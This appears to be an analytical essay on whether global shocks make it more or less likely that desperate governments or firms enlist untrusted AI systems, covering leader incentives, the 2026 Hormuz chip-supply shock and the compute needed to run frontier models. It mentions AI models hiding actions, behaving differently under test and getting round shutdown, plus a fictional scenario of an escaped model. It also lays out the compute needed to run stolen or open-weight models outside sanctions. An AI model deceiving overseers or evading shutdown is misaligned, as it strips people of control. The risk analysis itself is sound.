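# Whether global shocks make desperate AI gambles less likely

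## Why ruin invites an AI gamble, and what a shock changes

A desperate AI gamble is a decision by a government, armed group or company facing ruin to give real power to an AI system it has no good reason to trust. The people in charge may know that the system could turn on them, but they go ahead because carrying on as before would end in defeat, bankruptcy or prison. Global shocks are events such as major wars, pandemics, energy crises and financial crashes that harm many countries at around the same time. People who worry about desperate gambles usually expect these shocks to lead to more of them by making more actors desperate.

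That corollary is less certain than it seems, because the shock that makes a leader desperate also affects his AI chips, money, rivals and overseers, and some of those effects make the gamble harder or less attractive. To judge the net effect, we need to know why ruin makes a bad bet appealing. Political scientists worked that out in the 1990s for leaders who were losing wars.

### Gambling for resurrection

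Leaders often continue wars they are losing. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, traced this to a problem between a public and the chief executive who acts for it. The public does not see the intelligence that the executive sees, so it cannot tell whether a war was a sensible idea at the time. It has to keep or dismiss the leader based only on how the war turned out.

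Judging leaders by results deters adventurers, as intended, but it also harms the public. Voters sometimes throw out a leader who made the best decision available and had bad luck. And a leader who is losing a war has a reason to prolong it when a well-informed public would end it, because he would lose his job if it ended now. Downs and Rocke call this gambling for resurrection, which means taking a bad bet because it is the only way left to avoid losing office, a war or a company.

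The gamble appeals to a leader because his losses are capped. Suppose he would lose office if he accepted a peace with modest losses today, and would also lose office if his country were totally defeated next year. Fighting on offers a one in ten chance of victory. That is a bad bet for the country, which risks a nine in ten chance of total defeat when it could have settled for a modest loss, but defeat leaves the leader no worse off than the peace would. Shareholders of a nearly insolvent firm are in much the same position, because they lose their stake whether the firm fails by a little or by a lot.

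The Argentine invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 is a common example of such a gamble. General Leopoldo Galtieri was in trouble at home, seized the islands, lost them and fell from power the same year. As with most such decisions, we cannot prove that personal survival drove his.

Not every losing leader is in that position. Goemans's *War and Punishment* uses domestic politics to explain why the First World War continued after Germany's opening plan of attack failed. *Fighting for Survival* (2000) describes three possible fates for a leader after a defeat: keeping power, losing it, or losing it and then suffering exile, imprisonment or death. Leaders of mixed regimes, which exclude much of the population from power but are only partly repressive, can expect the third even after a moderate defeat. Goemans argues that these leaders refuse to lower their war aims when they learn that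 they will probably lose, and sometimes raise them. Democratic leaders in the same military position prefer to get out of the war to appease voters, and full autocrats prefer to get out so that their internal enemies do not overthrow them.

So bad news leads a leader to gamble only if he also has nothing left to save by conceding. Prorok, in a dissertation that applies the idea to civil wars, adds blame as a condition. Leaders whose own side holds them responsible for the war have an incentive to extend it, while leaders who can disown it have a way out. If Prorok is right, this complicates the usual story about global shocks, because a president whose economy collapsed along with everyone else's has an excuse that a president who wrecked his own economy lacks, and so may not need a long-shot gamble to survive.

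### What enlisting an untrusted AI would involve

An untrusted AI is a system whose users lack good evidence that it will pursue their aims once it has power. It might still serve them faithfully.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that the tests AI companies run before a release cannot show that a model is safe. No finite set of tests covers every situation the model will meet in use. A model that can recognise a test may also behave well until the test ends, so the results are trustworthy only if the model is already known to be honest, which is what the test was supposed to establish. Häggström calls the procedure circular and, strictly speaking, useless. "Useless" seems too strong, because a test can still reveal misbehaviour. But a clean result from a system capable of deception is weak evidence of safety, and a government under bombardment,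 with a copied model and a few weeks to decide, would probably do less testing than AI companies do.

Reckless AI enlistment means giving an AI system real power, such as weapons, networks, money or command, in order to escape defeat. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a work of fiction, gives the most detailed picture of it. The United States orders the shutdown of a model called Agent-4, which it judges more likely than not to have goals that conflict with those of its makers. Copies leak onto public websites, where any government with enough computing power can download and run one. The United States threatens sanctions against anyone who runs the model, and offers those who accept inspections a share of its computing power and access to a safer model. More than a dozen governments refuse the inspections because they fear that the United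 States will leave them behind for good, and they start running Agent-4 in their own data centres.

At first they give it only low-stakes tasks. Some then use it for cyberdefence and policing, and crime falls. When a major war looks close, many let the model direct the targeting of drone swarms and cruise missiles, and the most desperate leaders are the most willing. The United States and China have capable models of their own, so they have less reason to take the risk.

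The scenario makes it plausible that enlistment would happen in steps, each of which would seem tolerable to a government that had got used to the last. It also shows that an actor with a decent alternative gives up less by refusing. None of this is evidence about how real leaders would behave.

The real record of AI loss of control is thin. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the harm. They wrote in February 2026 that hard evidence of AI's potential for this did not yet exist. However, they listed warning signs from experiments and commercial use, including models that concealed their actions, changed their behaviour when they detected a test, or got around shutdown mechanisms. Their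 judgement does not cover the months since.

They assessed the behaviour of AI systems, not governments. No clear case is known of a state enlisting an AI it believed might turn on it, though one may have done so secretly, since it would have every reason to hide it. The evidence on desperate AI gambles is therefore indirect, and comes from losing wars, past crises and the supply of the hardware a gamble would need.

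### The enlistment inequality

A little arithmetic makes the leader's choice easier to follow. Count staying in power as worth 1 to him and losing power as worth 0. Then let

- s be his chance of survival without the AI,
- q be his chance of survival with it,
- p be the chance that the AI escapes his control, and
- c be the extra cost he assigns to that escape, on top of losing power, in the same units.

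Without the AI he can expect s. With it he can expect q, less the cost of an escape weighted by its probability. He enlists the AI if

**q − pc > s**

or, to put the same thing another way, if c is smaller than (q − s) / p.

A leader close to ruin might have a survival chance of s = 0.10, which the AI would raise to q = 0.30. He puts the chance that the AI escapes at p = 0.20. His gain in survival, 0.20, divided by p is 1, so he enlists the AI whenever c is below 1, meaning that its escape would add less to his misery than his office is worth to him. Even with the AI's help, he has a 70% chance of falling.

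A secure leader, with s = 0.80, gains nothing from the same AI, even if c is zero and he is indifferent to what an escaped AI might do. The model assumes that a leader whose AI escapes loses office, so with p = 0.20, q cannot exceed 0.80, which he already has. More generally, no leader whose s is at least 1 − p has any reason to gamble.

Even quite comfortable leaders may be tempted to enlist dubious AI if they believe that p is just 0.05, which raises the cut-off to 0.95. Ruin matters because it makes a leader willing to use an AI that he himself considers dangerous.

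Whether the inequality holds depends heavily on c. A leader who expects to be executed has little of his own left for an escaped AI to take, so for him c mostly measures how much he cares about what happens to everyone else. Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers, whereas the inequality doesn't require the leader to ask anyone, and it counts harm to the rest of the world only as far as he cares about it.

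Häggström also reports a figure that gives some sense of scale. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has put at 2% the highest probability of human extinction that he would accept in exchange for the benefits of advanced AI. The ruined leader has a ceiling of his own, which is (q − s) / c. With a gain of 0.20 and c equal to 1, he will accept anything below a 20% chance of escape. To bring his ceiling down to 2%, c would have to be 10. (An escape need not end in extinction, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing.)

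The numbers are invented, and the model is crude. All four quantities are beliefs, and a frightened leader has a strong incentive to persuade himself that p is small. He may also not reason this way, and there is some evidence that decision-makers under threat become cautious instead.

### Motive, capacity and restraint

An AI gamble takes the ability to gamble as well as the desire. Benjamin Most and Harvey Starr made the same point about war, using the terms "opportunity and willingness". A state goes to war only if it is able to fight and chooses to, so an explanation of war has to cover both.

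For AI gambles, it helps to split the idea into three parts. *Motive* is how much an actor thinks it would gain from the gamble, which in the inequality is the amount by which q − pc exceeds s. *Capacity* is the chips, power, money, staff and model access needed to carry the gamble out. *Restraint* is the rules, overseers, allies and domestic opponents able to stop it. Most and Starr would presumably have put restraint under one of their two headings, but it is separate here because a shock can strengthen a leader's motive and his opponents at the same time.

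An actor will gamble only if it has both motive and capacity, and if restraint fails. A besieged militia may have a strong motive but no data centre. A rich government with data centres may face a legislature that would remove the president for trying. Motive, capacity and restraint are not fully independent. An actor with few chips gets less help from its AI, which lowers q in the inequality and so weakens the motive too.

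### What a shock does to the calculation

There is a good case for expecting more gambles after a shock. A war or a crash lowers s for many actors within the same months. A state in trouble can usually borrow, ask an ally for weapons or wait for things to improve, but in a global crisis the lenders and allies have troubles of their own, so these options disappear just as more actors need them. Actors in a hurry also have less time for testing. And because a single escaped AI could harm people far beyond the country that enlisted it, even a small rise in each actor's willingness to gamble matters when added up over many actors.

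For example, under the inequality, a leader with s = 0.25, q = 0.30 and p = 0.20 enlists the AI only if c is below 0.25, so a person with even moderate concern for the consequences would decline. If a shock then cuts s to 0.10 and changes nothing else, the threshold rises to 1, although the AI is no better or safer than before.

But the argument depends on the assumption that the shock "changes nothing else." Suppose the same shock also deprives him of chips, electricity and engineers, so the AI could now raise his chances only to q = 0.12. The threshold falls to 0.10, below its level before the crisis. He is closer to ruin than he was but has less reason to gamble. With p and c unchanged, his motive shrinks whenever the shock lowers q more than it lowers s.

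A shock might do that, or block the gamble by other means, in several ways. Emergency oversight can give new people the power to refuse, although emergency powers can also override those who already had it. A rally effect, the rise in public support that some leaders enjoy after a crisis begins, raises s without any help from AI. Losses that also fall on rivals leave an actor no further behind, which matters if it feared being overtaken. Budgets and the attention of senior people go to fuel, hospitals or the front, and an ambitious AI project has to compete for what remains. A shock can also interrupt the manufacture and shipping of new AI chips, though that alone does not affect chips already installed.

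## How a shock reaches the supply of new AI chips

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the most powerful AI chips to order for firms such as Nvidia, which design them. It makes them mostly in Taiwan, which imports almost all of its fuel. TSMC's share of AI chips is even higher than its share of the world's contract chipmaking, which the research firm TrendForce estimates at 72.5% (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026).

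The supply chain for new AI chips is so narrow that it looks easy to break. If a global shock broke it, desperate actors would find it harder to get the hardware for a gamble. In 2026 a war closed the sea lane that had carried most of Taiwan's helium and a good part of its natural gas, which provides some evidence on whether shocks have this effect.

### From gas field to data centre

An advanced chip spends about three months in the factory while machines build it up layer by layer. A power cut can ruin half-finished wafers and reduce output immediately. But if a factory starts fewer wafers because of a gas shortage, it will keep shipping those already in production for about three months before its sales fall.

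Electricity has the smallest reserve. Gas-fired plants generate nearly half of Taiwan's power, and the island reportedly stores only about 11 days' worth of gas. If the gas ran out, Taiwan would still have power from coal plants, and the government could cut off households and other industries before it cut off TSMC. Still, power interruptions seriously disrupt chip factories. Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, lost power in a winter storm in February 2021 and needed about six weeks to get back to normal.

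Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers during etching, and it has few substitutes because it conducts heat well and reacts with almost nothing. Producers extract it from natural gas, so when a gas plant shuts down, it stops producing helium too. Qatar produces about a third of the world's supply. South Korean chipmakers reportedly had about six months' worth in stock when the 2026 crisis began. But liquid helium slowly boils away, so a container stranded in the Gulf for a couple of months arrives late and with less helium.

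The chip industry has lost a major source of gas before. Two Ukrainian companies that purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon, which is used in the lasers that print circuits, stopped work when Russia invaded in 2022. Neon prices soared, but chip factories kept running by using stockpiles, recycling gas and finding new suppliers.

Each AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of theirs in South Korea, so they depend on imported gas and helium much as TSMC does. Memory was already scarce at the end of 2025, so buyers had little finished stock to draw on.

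TSMC then joins the processor to its memory in a packaging process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！* (2026) reported that the company expands this capacity substantially every year and still cannot fully meet demand. A packaging plant already running at full capacity cannot make up lost production. If it stops for a week, that year's supply of AI chips falls by roughly a week's output, even if other factories keep making wafers and memory.

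Transport is less of a worry. Chipmakers send finished AI chips by air because the chips are light and valuable, so a blocked sea lane mostly delays fuel and chemicals bound for the factories.

A delivered chip is useless without a building and a power supply. According to ServerNews (2026), citing The Register, TSMC sends specialists to check how construction of American data centres is going and whether they will have electricity. It also allows for power shortages, building delays and scarce memory when it plans new factories. ServerNews also cites a June report that builders had started only half of the American data centres due to open in 2026. These delays make the supply of working AI hardware less sensitive to a shock. If chips are sitting unused for lack of buildings, a dip in deliveries lasting a month or two may not reduce the computing power available.

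### The closure of Hormuz

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran retaliated against ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and tanker traffic fell almost to zero. About 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas had been passing through the strait. Oil rose above $100 a barrel on 8 March and later peaked at $126. The war also damaged Ras Laffan, the industrial city where Qatar liquefies its gas and extracts its helium, so reopening the strait alone could not restore all the lost supply. Prices of helium, aluminium and fertiliser also rose.

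Taiwan was more exposed to this than any other major buyer. Its chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. In 2021 the share was 46%.

The crisis also lasted long enough to run down the stocks. Qatar had been supplying about a third of Taiwan's gas, so the 11 days' worth Taiwan had in storage could have replaced Qatar's share for about 33 days. South Korea's helium would have run out around the end of August if no more had arrived. The truces of April and June did not hold, and ships in and around the strait still came under attack in October. Factories relying only on their reserves would have run short by then.

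The closure of the strait did not reduce the supply of chips, at least from Taiwan. TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026) shows that revenue dipped about 1% between March and April, to NT$411 billion, and then rose every month to NT$515 billion in August. The summer figures are the best evidence, because wafers take about three months to make and those started after the closure would have begun reaching customers around June. In July TSMC (2026) forecast third-quarter revenue of between $44.6 billion and $45.8 billion. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reports that the company took in $46.72 billion, 41.2% more than a year earlier.

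Perhaps sales would have grown even faster without the war. Nobody can rerun the year, but the company's own forecasts give a rough idea. In January, before the attack, TSMC expected its dollar sales to grow by close to 30% in 2026. In July it expected slightly more than 40%. By October the forecast was 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), and the company expected between $52.3 billion and $54.3 billion in the fourth quarter. If the helium shortage had seriously hurt production, the forecasts ought to have gone down. (Higher prices may explain part of the increase.)

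New suppliers seem to explain much of the difference. Yu (2026), in *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US*, described supply moving from Qatar to the United States, the other big producer. Chipmakers could also afford higher helium prices. TSMC earned more than $10,000 for every wafer it shipped in the third quarter, so even a steep rise in the price of helium is a minor cost by comparison.

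That is reassuring about Hormuz but less so about other shocks. American gas fields were far from the fighting, and by mid-October oil flows through the strait had recovered to about 82% of their pre-war level. A crisis that hit Qatar and the United States together would leave chipmakers with far fewer alternative suppliers.

### Who went without

Revenue is a poor measure of output because it also increases when chip prices rise. Schilling (2026), in *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC*, gives the number of wafers that TSMC shipped in the third quarter of 2026, and TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) gives the figure for a year earlier. Toyo Keizai (2026) and Zacks' *Taiwan Semiconductor's Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Rise Y/Y* (2025) report the split of revenue by customer type. The remaining numbers in the table are calculated from these figures.

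| TSMC | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $33.1 billion | $46.7 billion | +41% |
| Wafers shipped (12-inch equivalent) | 4.085 million | 4.476 million | +10% |
| Revenue per wafer | $8,100 | $10,400 | +29% |
| Revenue from high-performance computing | $18.9 billion | $31.8 billion | +68% |
| Revenue from smartphones | $9.9 billion | $9.8 billion | about flat |

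So output grew by about a tenth during the crisis, not two-fifths. (Schilling says the 10% rise was over the previous quarter, which appears to be a slip.) The wafer count is also an imperfect measure, because a wafer from a newer process usually carries more computing power. TSMC's most advanced processes, 2 and 3 nanometre, brought in 41% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 23% a year earlier, when it was not yet selling 2 nanometre wafers. The supply of new computing power therefore probably grew by more than 10%, though these figures don't show exactly how much.

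Nearly all of the extra revenue came from high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips as well as processors for ordinary servers and PCs. Revenue from phone chips was about the same as the year before. Since the average wafer had become much more expensive, phone makers may well have received fewer wafers.

AI companies can outbid phone makers for memory because they have much more profit to give up. Suppose a phone sells for $200 and costs $180 to make, including $40 of memory. If memory doubles in price, the maker loses $20 on every phone and has to charge more or stop selling that model. Now suppose an AI chip sells for $30,000 and costs $8,000 to make, including $3,000 of memory. The same doubling cuts the profit on each chip from $22,000 to $19,000, which is no reason to make fewer. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real gap in margins.

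Memory makers had begun to favour AI customers before the war. High-bandwidth memory uses roughly three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so each factory that switches to it leaves less memory for other customers. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would drop Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to supply bigger customers in faster-growing markets. The research firm IDC warned that month that the shortage could shrink phone and PC sales in 2026. The Hormuz shock was therefore not the only cause of consumers' difficulties that year. In October TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, was still warning that more expensive components could hurt consumer products, but he described demand for advanced chips as strong, NOWnews reported.

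Smartphones accounted for 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter and high-performance computing for 68%. If phone makers and computing customers used the same production lines, and phone makers gave up their entire share, those lines could lose roughly 24% of their output (21 divided by 89) before computing customers received fewer chips. The true figure is probably lower, since phone makers have contracts and would fight for their share, and packaging and memory would still limit the number of finished AI chips. But a moderate shock to chipmaking could easily leave AI companies unaffected.

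This weakens the idea that shocks deprive desperate actors of chips, but more for some actors than for others. A poor government or a militia trying to buy AI chips in a shortage is in much the same position as the maker of the $200 phone. A rich state can outbid most of its competitors, and it can seize any chips or data centres on its own territory.

### When the buyers disappear

TSMC makes chips to order, so a financial crash can cut its production without damaging its factories. In the first quarter of 2009, after Lehman Brothers collapsed, TSMC's revenue was about 55% lower than a year before. The fall took about six months and was far larger than any the Hormuz crisis caused. By the third quarter of 2009, revenue was back above its early 2008 level.

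The pandemic, by contrast, increased demand for chips. World chip sales rose by about 7% in 2020 because people stuck at home bought laptops and companies bought servers. This surge in demand did more than factory closures to cause the shortage that followed.

A crash, however, leaves factories idle and suppliers eager to sell, so chips do not become scarce. An actor who still has money can buy them for less and get them sooner than before. That might help a government that can borrow or print money, though not a ruined company. A crash would thus reduce the world's stock of new AI chips but make them easier to get for some of the actors most likely to gamble.

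### A blockade or invasion of Taiwan

Taiwan got through 2026 by buying gas and helium from other suppliers, which a Chinese blockade would prevent. With all gas imports cut off, its stocks would last 11 days at the normal rate of use. Halving consumption would stretch them to 22 days but cut the island's electricity by about a quarter. Coal stocks would last longer, and the government could give chip factories priority, so TSMC might keep some lines running for weeks. But TSMC also depends on materials from abroad, and finished chips would have to leave by air, so exports might well stop before production did.

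Most published estimates of the damage are in money. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated in 2021 that a year without Taiwan's contract chipmakers would cost the world's electronics companies $490 billion in revenue. If the loss were permanent, other countries would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace the factories. The revenue estimate assumes the extreme case of a complete halt. It also predates the AI boom and is almost certainly too low by now, since TSMC alone would sell more than $200 billion a year at the rate it forecasts for the end of 2026. In 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost the world economy about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, and that a blockade would cost about half as much.

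TSMC shipped about 1.5 million wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026. A full halt in Taiwan would remove most of that supply, because the company's foreign factories still produce a small share of it.

Production outside Taiwan is growing slowly. A 2024 report from the two organisations behind the $490 billion figure put Taiwan's share of the world's capacity for chips below 10 nanometres at 69% in 2022, with the rest in South Korea. It projected that Taiwan's share would fall to 47% by 2032 and the American share would rise from nothing to 28%. These percentages overstate the alternatives to Taiwan for AI customers, because the South Korean capacity belongs to Samsung, which makes few of the leading AI chips. Wei has claimed that every AI customer currently works with TSMC.

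TSMC's first advanced factory in Arizona began production in late 2024. NOWnews gives the third quarter of 2027 as the target for a second factory there, and 2028 for a 3 nanometre factory in Japan. But over the next few years TSMC also plans to build 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*. The first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona, which Nvidia celebrated in October 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for packaging before it could become a working chip. Until packaging plants elsewhere can handle the volume, a blockade of Taiwan would hold up American-made AI chips too.

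How long the loss lasted would depend on what happened to the factories and their staff. After a short blockade, TSMC could probably restart undamaged factories within weeks or months, judging by the experience in Austin. An invasion that wrecked the factories, or scattered the engineers who run them, would mean starting again elsewhere. TSMC began building in Arizona in 2021 and took more than three years to begin production, even in peacetime and with support from suppliers and staff in Taiwan. The estimate of at least three years therefore looks optimistic for wartime. China might lose a smaller share of its supply than the United States, because Chinese companies already make less advanced AI chips on the mainland, though they also rely on imported equipment.

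Only a global shock that physically cuts off Taiwan is likely to remove most of the supply of new AI chips, and it could do so within weeks. An energy crisis on the scale of 2026 seems to reduce supply little or not at all in the first seven months if Taiwan can still trade. A crash could halve production within two quarters if AI companies cut their orders as sharply as TSMC's customers did in 2009. But a war over Taiwan could also leave a large, well-equipped government facing defeat with its existing chips still running.

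## How much computing a desperate actor needs

A halt in chip production only stops a gamble that needs new chips. How many chips an actor needs depends mostly on how it gets its AI. It could train a new frontier model (one that rivals the best in the world), rent access to someone else's, or use its own machines to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's consent. Training takes more than ten thousand times as many chips as running a single copy, so a shock that rules out training may barely affect an actor who only wants to run a finished model.

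### Training a frontier model

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes leading systems that have more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

The biggest training run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can sustain perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training. At that speed, 100,000 H100s would take nearly five months to complete a run of that size, and a server with eight would take about 5,000 years.

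In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argued that the rising cost of frontier training makes it unaffordable for almost every company. He assumed that progress would keep requiring ever more compute, and acknowledged that better algorithms, or methods for spreading training across many sites, would weaken his argument.

Almost any severe shock could stop a project like this by halting chip deliveries, driving away lenders, or cutting power for weeks at a time. Even without a shock, a leader who expects to lose a war this summer can't wait for a training run that ends in the winter. Training is therefore a realistic option only for a few governments and companies that already have the data centres, and most of those have finished models they could use instead.

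### Renting someone else's

An actor who rents chips needs only money and an internet connection. Renting eight chips for a year would cost about $210,000 at an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026. An increase of that size would add about $60,000, which is unlikely to deter a government fighting for survival.

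The owner of the machines is a bigger obstacle. Companies that sell access to closed models, whose files they don't release, can filter customers' requests. The model card for *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, gives a small example. Moonshot ran several rival models on 80 coding tasks, some involving cybersecurity, and the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol blocked 10 of the tasks. A customer who rents bare chips and loads an open-weight model avoids such filters, but the chips' owner can still close the account.

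Few owners would have to agree. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All five are American, so US sanctions can close most of the market to a customer. But Epoch AI notes that Chinese customers may generally use AI chips in data centres outside China unless they are on a sanctions list or break the rules on end use.

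Cloud providers have cut off governments and companies in wartime. Microsoft began suspending cloud services for Russian organisations in March 2024 to comply with European sanctions. In September 2025 it disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military intelligence unit, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft did this even though Israel was under no American sanctions. But the unit had reportedly moved its data elsewhere before the cut-off, and an actor who expects to lose access can do the same.

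Some customers also hide who they are. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian hackers were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among the state-backed groups it had identified. They mostly used it for research, translation and debugging code. Covert accounts work for that, but a government could hardly rely on one to run its air defences, because the provider might discover and close it during an attack.

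A failing AI company could also lose access to its compute. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of theirs, so either could own a powerful model but have nowhere to run it if it stopped paying its cloud providers.

### Fitting a model into one server

An actor with its own machines and an open-weight model needs nobody's permission to run it. The main technical requirement is that the model fits in the chips' memory. A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers set during training, and developers can store each one in as little as 4 bits without losing much quality. At 4 bits each, 1.05 trillion parameters take up 4.2 trillion bits, or 525 gigabytes (GB). A standard server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB of memory, which is enough to hold the whole model and leave 115 GB free.

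Real models are slightly larger than this calculation suggests, partly because developers store some parameters more precisely. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion parameters and takes up about 555 GB, according to *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%*, a page offering a smaller version for people with less memory. The page recommends the full model to owners of eight H100s, which have 80 GB of memory each.

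Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is too large for one of the older servers. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 GB at 4 bits each, so an actor would need at least three of those servers, or one with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which together have more than 2,000 GB of memory. According to Kargwal's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3*, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips to run the model efficiently.

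The best open-weight models are therefore getting harder to run, though running them is still cheap by military standards. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so eight cost a few hundred thousand dollars and 64 cost a few million. A militia with a foreign sponsor could afford that, but it would also have to find a seller.

### From one copy to thousands

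A server with one copy of a model can work on many tasks at once. It loads the parameters once and sets aside memory for each session to keep track of the text already processed. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a session of about 8,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) with Kimi K2.6 takes up roughly 0.28 GB. Eight H100s have 85 GB left after loading that model, which is enough for about 300 such sessions. An agent working through a large body of software might need to keep 128,000 tokens in memory, and the server would have room for only about 20 sessions of that size. The sessions would also run slowly on H100s, which are old chips.

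Twenty AI agents could help a general staff plan, or try to break into a few networks. They couldn't direct drones along a whole front, police a country or defend thousands of computer networks at once. A leader who hopes that AI will reverse a defeat probably wants something on that larger scale. He also has to allow for losing a server to a missile or a power cut.

Epoch AI also estimated what a much larger machine could do, a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips. Each time the rack produces a token for every session, it has to read the model's 500 GB of parameters from memory, whether it is serving ten sessions or 500. Adding sessions therefore raises total output until the chips have no spare capacity for arithmetic. This happens at about 870 sessions per rack with inputs of 8,000 tokens, and at 130 with inputs of 25,000 tokens, because longer texts need more arithmetic. Beyond that point,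 adding sessions slows down the others without raising total output.

By these figures, 10,000 simultaneous sessions would take about 12 racks (some 860 chips) with the shorter inputs, or 77 racks (some 5,500 chips) with the longer ones. Real machines produce less than they could in theory, and Epoch AI cut its estimate of a rack's output by more than a third after comparing its model with actual tests. Adding racks to make up for that would raise the 5,500 chips to roughly 9,000.

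That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about as much as a few modern fighter jets. Most militias couldn't afford that, though many governments could. It would also use less than half a percent of the 1.9 million GB200 chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025. A shock could destroy most of the world's AI chips and still leave enough for several governments to do this, if they could get hold of the chips.

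### How good the available models are

Open-weight models are only a little worse than the best closed ones. Since January 2026 they have trailed by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The gap seems to be wider in hacking, which may matter more in a war. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. In October Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

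CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rates GLM-5.2 less highly. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. These findings are compatible, because a few months can make a large difference when progress is fast. AISI says that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

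In the enlistment inequality, a weaker model lowers q, the leader's chance of survival with the AI's help. The size of the drop depends on his enemy. A model six months behind the best could be very useful against an army that has no AI. If the enemy has the newest closed models, its defenders may already have found and fixed the weaknesses that an older model would exploit.

This also limits how dangerous the gamble is today. If current open-weight models are too weak to reverse the course of a war, they are probably also too weak to escape and cause a catastrophe. But they lag the best closed models by only months, so an actor with a few servers will probably be able to do next year what those closed models can do now, unless developers stop publishing their models.

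A desperate actor who stole a model would not have to wait. The AI Futures Project's scenario relies on a leak. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of the five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. A company below that level probably can't keep out criminal gangs or disloyal employees, though companies may have improved since 2024. The stolen model might be too large for the thief's machines, since Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5 is significantly bigger than Kimi K2.6.

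### What is left when production stops

Suppose AI chip production stopped and 10% of the working chips failed each year. After two years, the world would still have 81% of its original computing power. That would be 9% of what it would have had if its computing power had instead tripled each year, growing to nine times the original level.

Tripling is now a little too fast. The stock did roughly triple in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, but its more recent *Data Insights* gives growth of 2.6 times in a year. (A similar figure, growth of about 2.5 times a year since 2024 in Epoch AI's data, describes the capacity added each quarter, which is a different quantity from the total stock.)

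The failure rate is less certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates only that AI hardware generally lasts several years, and calls the exact figure controversial. Meta's training of its Llama 3 model in 2024 provides a rough check. Faulty chips and chip memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days on 16,384 chips. At that pace, about 9% of the chips would cause an interruption each year. Many of them presumably worked again after a restart or repair, so 10% may be pessimistic in peacetime. A country that can't buy spare parts or cool its data centres properly might lose more, so the table also shows a rate of 20%.

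| Time since production stopped | Stock left if 10% fail each year | Stock left if 20% fail each year | Stock if it had kept growing 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 95% | 89% | 1.6 times today's |
| 1 year | 90% | 80% | 2.6 times today's |
| 2 years | 81% | 64% | 6.8 times today's |
| 3 years | 73% | 51% | 17.6 times today's |

Installing chips already delivered could offset these losses at first. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same work. By its estimate, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. If production had stopped then, and owners had installed the other 4 million but lost 10% of the total each year, about 16.2 million would still have worked after two years, slightly more than were running at the start.

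Software improves in the meantime. One common method, speculative decoding, uses a small model to guess the next few tokens, which the large model checks in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that it multiplies total output by 1.6 to 2. Doubling output with such methods would offset more than six years of chip failures at 10% a year.

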